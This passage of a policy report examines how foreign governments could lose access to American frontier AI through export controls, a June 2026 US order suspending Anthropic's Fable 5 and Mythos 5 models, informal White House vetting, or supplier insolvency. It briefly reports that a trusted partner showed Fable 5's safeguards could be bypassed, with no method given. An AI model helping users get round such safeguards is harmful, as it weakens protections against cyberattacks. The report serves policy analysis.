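| Period | Was the worldwide licence rule in the regulations? | Did a Malaysian company need a licence for the most advanced chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 13 January 2025 | No | No |
| 13 January to 12 May 2025 | Yes, with compliance due on 15 May | Not yet |
| 13 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes, but BIS did not enforce it against Malaysia | No |
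| From 19 November 2026 | No | Yes, under the five-country rule |

In practice, the Malaysian company did not need a licence until the day the worldwide requirement ended. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. A beneficiary state could therefore lose access because of what private companies did on its territory.

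The rule's other main control covers data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, of which China matters most here. Before this rule, BIS mostly did not restrict remote computing. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could often rent them in another country. From May 2025, however, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a model trained on the chips was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

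The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, as would a few hundred of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Most large commercial data centres could cross the threshold with one big Chinese customer.

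The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control counts data centres linked to share work as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. The control also applies to chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later rented to a Chinese customer. For example, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that had been renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese software company since 2025 would have to get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". The rule would exempt the rental if the customer were a retailer using the chips only to recommend products to shoppers.

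Morrison Foerster also says BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice may therefore have to defend its past conduct as well as change its business.

A beneficiary state that received chips under a treaty would have to enforce these limits too. Its data centre operators would need to know who owns their customers and whether any of them has a Chinese parent company. That may be a reasonable condition for access, but American officials could lower the threshold later, and the state would have little say in the decision.

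The November rule removed a control on model weights by deleting classification 4E091, which had remained in the regulations, unenforced, since January 2025. This matters to any country hoping to hold a frontier model's weights on its own soil. OpenAI, for example, would no longer face that control if it placed a model in Abu Dhabi. It could still decline to do so under its own security policy, and the government could still stop it with an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company.

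### What the export programme offers

The same government also promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which the Commerce Department backs complete packages of American AI. Companies apply in groups led by an American company, and each package must cover hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Normally at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can provide most of the hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country.

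A designated package may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. The call for proposals, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), promises one or more of these benefits, and only when American officials judge them to be in the national interest. It then lists what designation does not guarantee:

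- approval of an export licence
- financing, insurance or any other federal support
- government advocacy in any particular form
- that a foreign buyer will choose the package.

The department also remains free to support a competitor. The first item on this list matters most to a buyer. Faster review shortens the wait for a decision but does not make approval more likely, so a country that had chosen a designated package could still be refused its chips.

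The foreign buyer has no formal role in designation. A group of companies can apply without naming a customer, and the benefits go to the companies. Under the call, American officials will help sell a designated package. Designation does not require the companies to keep running the service for a country that has bought it, or the government to keep allowing it.

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the call closed on 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), issued on 6 July, names no designated package and says that the Commerce Secretary will decide after consulting other agencies. The department's timetable allows 14 business days to check that an application is complete and 60 days to decide on it, which would put the last decisions in the second half of September. OpenAI's title in the programme, "anchor partner",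 resembles "anchor member", the call's term for the lead company in a group.

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the federal agency that finances American exports, offers loans, loan guarantees and insurance alongside the programme. In May 2026 it launched an initiative called ExportAI (EXIM, 2026), since renamed ExportSI because federal agencies now use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. If the Commerce Department has designated an export, EXIM can also count some of its foreign-made content when deciding how much to finance. In one example, this raises the bank's support by about a third, or more than $80 million. Borrowers must still meet the bank's usual standards and show a reasonable prospect of repayment.

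The American government comes closest to guaranteeing these deals through export credit insurance, which pays an American exporter if the foreign customer doesn't pay, and loan guarantees, which protect the lender. Neither compensates a country that loses access. If a state borrowed $500 million with such a guarantee to buy a data centre and then lost the right to new chips, it would still owe the money.

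The loan could still give the state some protection. A country that loses the use of its data centre may stop repaying, so the bank would have a financial reason to argue against a cut-off. But the bank does not issue export licences, and a possible loss of $500 million might matter little in a security dispute.

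## What happened when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026?

The export controls described so far mostly concern chips, and companies often have weeks or months to adapt to them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models that were already running, and foreign users lost access to both the same evening. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported the next day that this was the first such measure to target specific AI models.

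Both models came from Anthropic. In April the company had given its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic considered a wider release too risky. By early June about 200 firms had access through this scheme, Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

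| Date | What happened | Position of users outside the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Fable 5 available |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone | Neither model |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations | Neither model |
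| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Neither model yet |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5 available; Mythos 5 still under discussion for foreign partners |

### Nineteen days

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report, quotes it. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

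Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because foreign nationals in the United States, such as an Indian student in Boston, would still have had access.

Foreign users lost Anthropic's newest model but kept the previous generation. All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order did not affect competing companies either. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission, for example, still had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

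The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped without warning, but few foreign users can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been out for three days. The systems most likely to have been disrupted were those that switch to the latest model automatically, which Greenberg Traurig singles out as a risk. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took this away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

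The Next Web reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, and that an anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. An American official gave the New York Post a similar answer. According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), the official said exempting another country would be "completely illogical" given the purpose of the restrictions.

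The official had a point, because if people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, they could do it from London as well as from anywhere else. A British exemption would also have been hard to apply, since Anthropic would have had to identify which of its users were British citizens. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported at the time that American officials had indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for Britain alone.

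Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and failed to diversify, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* reports that governments at the G7 summit that week discussed giving "trusted partners" broader access to advanced American models.

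The first organisations to get a model back were American. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies on it (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government still could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

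Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesperson was looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos.

Anthropic made concessions to reach this point. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests from users everywhere. It promised US officials early access to future models, staff to help with their tests, computing power for their research, and advance copies of its reports on security threats. It made no comparable promises to the foreign governments whose citizens had lost access.

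### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter to one company, Anthropic. Officials can issue such a letter without publishing it, inviting comments or getting other departments to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

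Lutnick cited two provisions, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One is a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The essay argues that the first is an odd choice, because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and Lutnick did not name any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

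Four members of Congress from both parties had similar doubts. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the legal notice and consultation process for controls on emerging technology. They also asked what criteria it would use to lift the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide. A foreign ministry that had planned to use Fable 5 would have needed the same answers.

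The order relied on the deemed-export rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. For instance, if a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

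These rules apply only to exports, and it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as one. When someone in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server, typically in the United States, and the user receives only the answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as giving access to a capability without transferring possession of the technology. That distinction is consistent with BIS's earlier advice that its export rules did not cover remote computing.

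The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless called the legal framework "facially plausible". Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
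- **The answers.** The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, an answer that helps someone to build it might be controlled too.
- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over a network. To justify a ban on all use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

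The Harvard essay disputes the theories that would reach ordinary users. It points out that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help to build. Answers that nobody has requested also do not exist yet, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read. It excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, partly reconstruct the source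 code from it. So it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn every use of a model into an export.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their respective verdicts, "plausible" and "novel and uncertain", suggest. Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that remote use is an export, and wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's wording weakens the theory about answers, which was Rozenshtein's best argument that the department's authority covers ordinary users. The department's claim over the weights therefore looks much stronger than its claim over a customer who types questions into a website.

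Other laws might give the government a stronger legal basis. The essay discusses the sanctions that the Treasury already uses to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit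 therefore set no precedent that a customer could use against a later order.

Congress could settle the matter through the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for "remote access", which U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service. Its supporters are mostly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, but the definition could also cover access to a hosted model. The House thought the bill was needed, which suggests, as Rozenshtein notes, that BIS did not already have this power.

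The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Even without the bill, BIS's November 2026 rule restricts some remote use of chips.

If the bill became law, foreign customers would lose their best legal argument. They might gain some predictability if BIS then wrote general rules, but BIS could also keep sending letters.

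### Was the order justified?

The government's case became public mainly through David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government imposed the export control as a reluctant last resort, in his account. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

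Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the process. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It argued that no safeguard resists every attempt, so applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

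The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company was losing business every day the order lasted. But more than 80 security leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, supported it in an open letter that described its models as only an incremental advance on rival systems. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Asked in Congress whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks.

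The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this bypass was. The government has a better argument if the order was a precaution. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, and only safeguards separate it from Fable 5. An official who hears of one gap in those safeguards can't tell over a weekend whether there are others. That would justify a short pause while experts checked. An indefinite ban with no published reasons or conditions for lifting it is harder to justify, especially if officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, as Rozenshtein reports. Some observers suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

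### Who chooses the users of new models?

The administration was also able to limit access without a letter. On the day the administration cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners approved by the government.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now deciding, through a programme called Gold Eagle, which companies and other organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

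The White House may well be right in law, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June did not compel companies to cooperate. It asked them to share models with the government up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Companies still had reasons to cooperate. When a member of Congress asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

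In August, leading AI companies agreed at a White House meeting to a framework for government review, but this did not make the rules clearer. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. An allied government could find out whether it was a trusted partner only by asking the US government. Omran Sharaf, a UAE official responsible for advanced technology, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

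An informal government request leaves a foreign customer with less to challenge than an export order does, because there may be no document to take to court and no licence to apply for. The customer's contract is unlikely to help either. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI give customers no right to receive a new model, so withholding one at the government's request does not breach the contract.

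### The British testers

The same uncertainty affected the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release but had not seen Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute while giving similar American organisations access.

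Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before the institute tested them. The reason given was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic might withhold a model from the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

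The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was by then preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI.

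Britain's memorandum with Anthropic did not help in this dispute, because it is not legally binding. The loss was smaller than in June, since British businesses could still use released models. But a beneficiary state would also need testers to check what the supplier delivered, and it could not rely on the supplier's home government to decide when those testers could see a model.

### How far a supplier's promise reaches

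Anthropic had strong reasons to keep serving its foreign customers in June, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and thought the order was wrong. It objected within hours but still complied the same evening. Even a good legal argument was of little immediate use, because testing it would have risked criminal penalties. A company can promise to object to an order, negotiate and restore service as soon as the law allows, as Anthropic did, but it cannot promise that access will continue.

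In a paper on the June events, the University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Britain's failed appeal is consistent with this advice, because Starmer was asking for a favour and had no earlier American commitment to invoke. The failure suggests that friendship alone is a poor substitute for such a commitment.

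The models came back after 19 days, about 5 percent of a year. That would have breached a contract promising access for 95 percent of the year by less than a day. The interruption looks minor by that measure, but a later one could last much longer.

In June the government objected to a specific technical weakness, which Anthropic could fix with a better filter. If officials cut off a country over a trade dispute, or because they considered a model too powerful for any foreigner, the supplier would have nothing to fix. Foreign users could also still use older models in June, and a broader order could block those too. Nobody had yet spent years reorganising hospitals or ministries around Fable 5, so the episode is weak evidence of how much a cut-off would harm a state that had.

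Americans had also lost access to the models, which probably helped shorten the ban. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle quickly because a long dispute could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The customer that went to court was American. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If suppliers build such checks, a later order could leave every American user connected, and fewer people in Washington would have a reason to push for its end.

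## What happens to promised access if the company becomes insolvent?

A country can also lose access because its supplier runs out of money. A company is insolvent when it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Anthropic and OpenAI signed most of the documented access agreements, and both can sustain their spending only if their sales keep growing.

### What the accounts show

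Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026) give the main figures from its filing. OpenAI is still privately held, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations. The OpenAI figures below are from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

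| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion, after adjustments |
| Money available | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line | $130 billion in early December |
| Future spending | $895.4 billion committed, $70 billion of it due within 12 months | $856 billion planned for computing |

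The columns aren't exactly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan, and the company may not have signed contracts for all of it.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor guide to its solvency, because $94 billion of it was an accounting charge on its financing agreements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The November share sale then raised $81 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), or more than $100 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina,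 2026).

Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to worry about the company. The $70 billion due within a year is roughly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill however little its customers use, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future service.

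OpenAI is using up its money much faster. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion in total from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, it will burn another $233 billion after this year and would have to find roughly $100 billion beyond the $130 billion it has. In December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The forecasts are also based on revenue tripling in 2027, although annualised revenue hardly moved between September and November.

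Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks likely to run out of money in 2027, though OpenAI is more exposed. The probability of failure can't be calculated from their accounts, because it depends on whether investors keep funding them, and investors can change their minds faster than a company can cut its costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 academic paper on AI liability, argued that an unexpected liability of about $20 billion, for instance after an AI disaster, would bankrupt most AI startups. That is about a seventh of the money available to Anthropic or OpenAI today, but a larger disaster that also frightened investors could still bankrupt either company.

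A beneficiary state needs access for decades, and these figures provide little evidence about the years after 2030. A state with several suppliers isn't fully protected either, because a collapse in demand for AI would hit all of them at once.

### A Chapter 11 case with a ministry as customer

The ministry in the earlier example pays $10 million a year for access and would need $60 million to move to another model. If its supplier files for bankruptcy in the United States, there are two main procedures, according to *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a textbook chapter on licensing. Under Chapter 7, the company ceases all operations and a trustee sells its assets. Under Chapter 11, it keeps trading while it reorganises its debts, and must maintain its assets for the benefit of its creditors. A large AI company would very probably choose Chapter 11, since its business is worth more while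 its customers still have access. The ministry's staff might therefore notice no change on the first day.

The bankruptcy filing freezes most legal action against the company. Under this "automatic stay", the ministry can't sue over earlier failures of service without the bankruptcy court's permission. It may also be unable to end the contract. In 1987 an appeals court held that Codex violated the stay by ending, on its own, a contract to buy computer equipment from a bankrupt supplier. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code also overrides most clauses that end a contract merely because one party is insolvent. OpenAI's standard terms contain such a clause, but a ministry might not be able to enforce it.

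Section 365 then lets the company keep or reject each unfinished contract, with the court's approval. To keep one, it must remedy any past defaults and give adequate assurance that it will perform in future. Rejecting one counts as a breach. In Chapter 11 the company can delay this choice until the court confirms its reorganisation plan, although the ministry may ask for an earlier deadline. In the meantime the ministry generally has to keep paying.

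A bankrupt company keeps its profitable contracts. A bank that pays full price is unlikely to lose access, but a beneficiary state that pays a treaty price below cost would be among the first customers to lose it. A government with only a memorandum of understanding would be in a still weaker position, because it would have no claim against the company.

### Why a licence does not keep the servers on

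American bankruptcy law gives special protection to customers who license intellectual property. In 1985 a court let Richmond Metal Finishers, a bankrupt company, cancel a licence to a metal-coating process for which its customer Lubrizol had already paid a lot of money. Technology companies protested, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt company now rejects such a licence, the customer can keep its rights instead of treating the contract as over. But the section, reproduced in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), gives the customer no right to "specific performance" except to enforce exclusivity, so the customer can't make the company carry out the rest of the contract.

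Section 365(n) is nearly useless to a ministry with hosted access, because it obliges nobody to answer the ministry's requests to the model. A court might also decide that hosted access is a service, which the section doesn't cover. Virginia's state IT agency (VITA) warns its buyers in *Bankruptcy of supplier* that the section doesn't preserve maintenance and support. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) adds that the protection lasts only for the term of the contract, so customers should write clear renewal rights into the contract.

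Customers who hold a copy are much better protected. Inslaw, a software company, filed for bankruptcy in 1985 during a dispute with the US Department of Justice over a system for tracking court cases. The department kept using the software and installed it in 23 more offices. In 1991 an appeals court ruled that this did not violate the automatic stay, because the department already possessed the copies and claimed a right to use them. Inslaw could still sue for breach of contract in another court. A ministry with model weights on its own servers could make a similar argument, and its service would continue during the dispute.

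### The claim and the sale

Once the company rejects the contract, the ministry can claim damages without having to prove a breach, which would be its main difficulty after an export order. But it ranks as an unsecured creditor, behind lenders with collateral, and the cap in the standard terms would normally limit its claim to the previous year's fees of $10 million. If unsecured creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the ministry gets $2 million towards a move that costs $60 million. Anthropic might argue for less, on the grounds that its terms let it end the contract on 30 days' notice and so entitled the ministry to at most another month of service. Any fees the ministry had paid in advance would normally become part of the same unsecured claim.

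A sale is usually the creditors' best hope of repayment, and a frontier model's weights would be among the company's most valuable assets. With the court's approval, the company can generally sell assets free of existing claims. It can also transfer contracts to the buyer, even those that forbid a transfer, if the buyer gives adequate assurance of performing them. The buyer chooses which contracts to take, so a rival that wanted the weights for research could decline the ministry's contract and owe the ministry nothing.

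The same goes for a promise of access the company made under a treaty, unless the home state made that promise a condition of the sale. The beneficiary state could bid for the weights, but the American government can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), must balance its stockholders' interests with those of people materially affected by its conduct. A government that had reorganised its hospitals around Claude would surely be among them. That might help the government while the company was financially healthy, but it wouldn't put the government ahead of any creditor if the company became insolvent.

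### Who owns the servers

Anthropic mostly runs its models in other companies' data centres. Kahn reports that it is due to spend at least $389.9 billion on cloud services from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, the law would stop these companies from cutting it off merely for filing, but they would expect payment for each new month of service.

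A supplier might file for bankruptcy mainly to escape its contracts for computing power. If it rejected half of them, it would save a lot of money but would have to ration its remaining capacity. A customer could then lose much of its promised capacity even if the supplier survived and never formally rejected that customer's contract.

An AI company could lose some of its computing power without going bankrupt. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to *Meet the father of Claude* by the investment site InterCapital. Anthropic plans to build more infrastructure of its own, which would reduce this risk but add to its fixed costs. Financial trouble can also start at the data-centre companies. CoreWeave, which rents out servers for AI, lost 12 percent of its market value on the day investors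 read of OpenAI's flat revenue, though bad news about the chipmaker Nvidia contributed to the fall.

Several cloud companies already sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, so they have the servers and commercial relationships to take over service quickly. A beneficiary state that bought its access through a large cloud provider might have a smoother transition than one that bought directly, if the provider wanted to keep the state as a customer.

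### Two satellite networks that governments rescued

Governments have saved international networks from insolvency before. Iridium, a satellite telephone company backed by the electronics maker Motorola, spent about $5 billion on a network that worked almost anywhere on Earth. It began commercial service in November 1998 and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in August 1999, with far fewer customers than it needed. About 55,000 customers, many of whom had paid around $3,000 for a handset, lost service when Iridium ended commercial operations in March 2000, and Motorola prepared to steer the satellites into the atmosphere to burn up.

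To keep the Iridium network running, the US Defense Department signed a two-year, $72 million contract in December 2000 for unlimited use by 20,000 government users, with options that could raise the total to $252 million by 2007. The contract gave an immediate income to Iridium Satellite, a new company that had agreed to buy the network's assets for about $25 million. Iridium Satellite relaunched commercial service in spring 2001. By then the old company's ordinary customers had been without service for about a year, and the new owner had no duty to compensate them.

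OneWeb, a London-based company, was building a satellite internet network when its main investor, SoftBank, declined to provide more money. OneWeb filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2020 with 74 satellites in orbit. In July, the British government and Bharti Global, part of an Indian conglomerate, won the auction for the company by committing $500 million each, and it left bankruptcy in November. OneWeb had no ordinary users to cut off because it did not begin commercial service until 2021. Its largest unsecured creditor, the launch company Arianespace, was owed about $238 million and received a revised contract for 16 more launches because the new owners needed its rockets.

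Both rescuers acted for their own reasons. The Pentagon wanted secure telephones from Iridium, and Britain wanted a stake in space technology through OneWeb. A foreign government that depended on Iridium in March 2000 could only hope that the Americans would find the network useful. Britain's stake also brought a new risk. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian space agency refused to launch 36 OneWeb satellites unless Britain sold its shares.

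An AI company would be harder to rescue cheaply than Iridium was. Iridium's satellites were already in orbit, and most of them worked until their replacements arrived between 2017 and 2019. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a rescuer that wanted to preserve frontier access would also have to pay for the next model.

### Keeping the service running

Some countries have special insolvency rules for essential services. Under a British special administration regime, a court appoints an administrator whose main duty is to keep the service running, and the government can lend money for this. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, at least 1.5 million customers kept their electricity and gas. The government initially set aside about £1.7 billion, and the administrators ran the company until Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022.

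American law has something similar for railways, where the court and the trustee must consider the public interest as well as the creditors' interests. It has no such regime for AI suppliers, so Congress would have to create one. A treaty would have to ensure that it covered foreign beneficiaries, since an administrator short of computing power would otherwise be tempted to serve American hospitals first.

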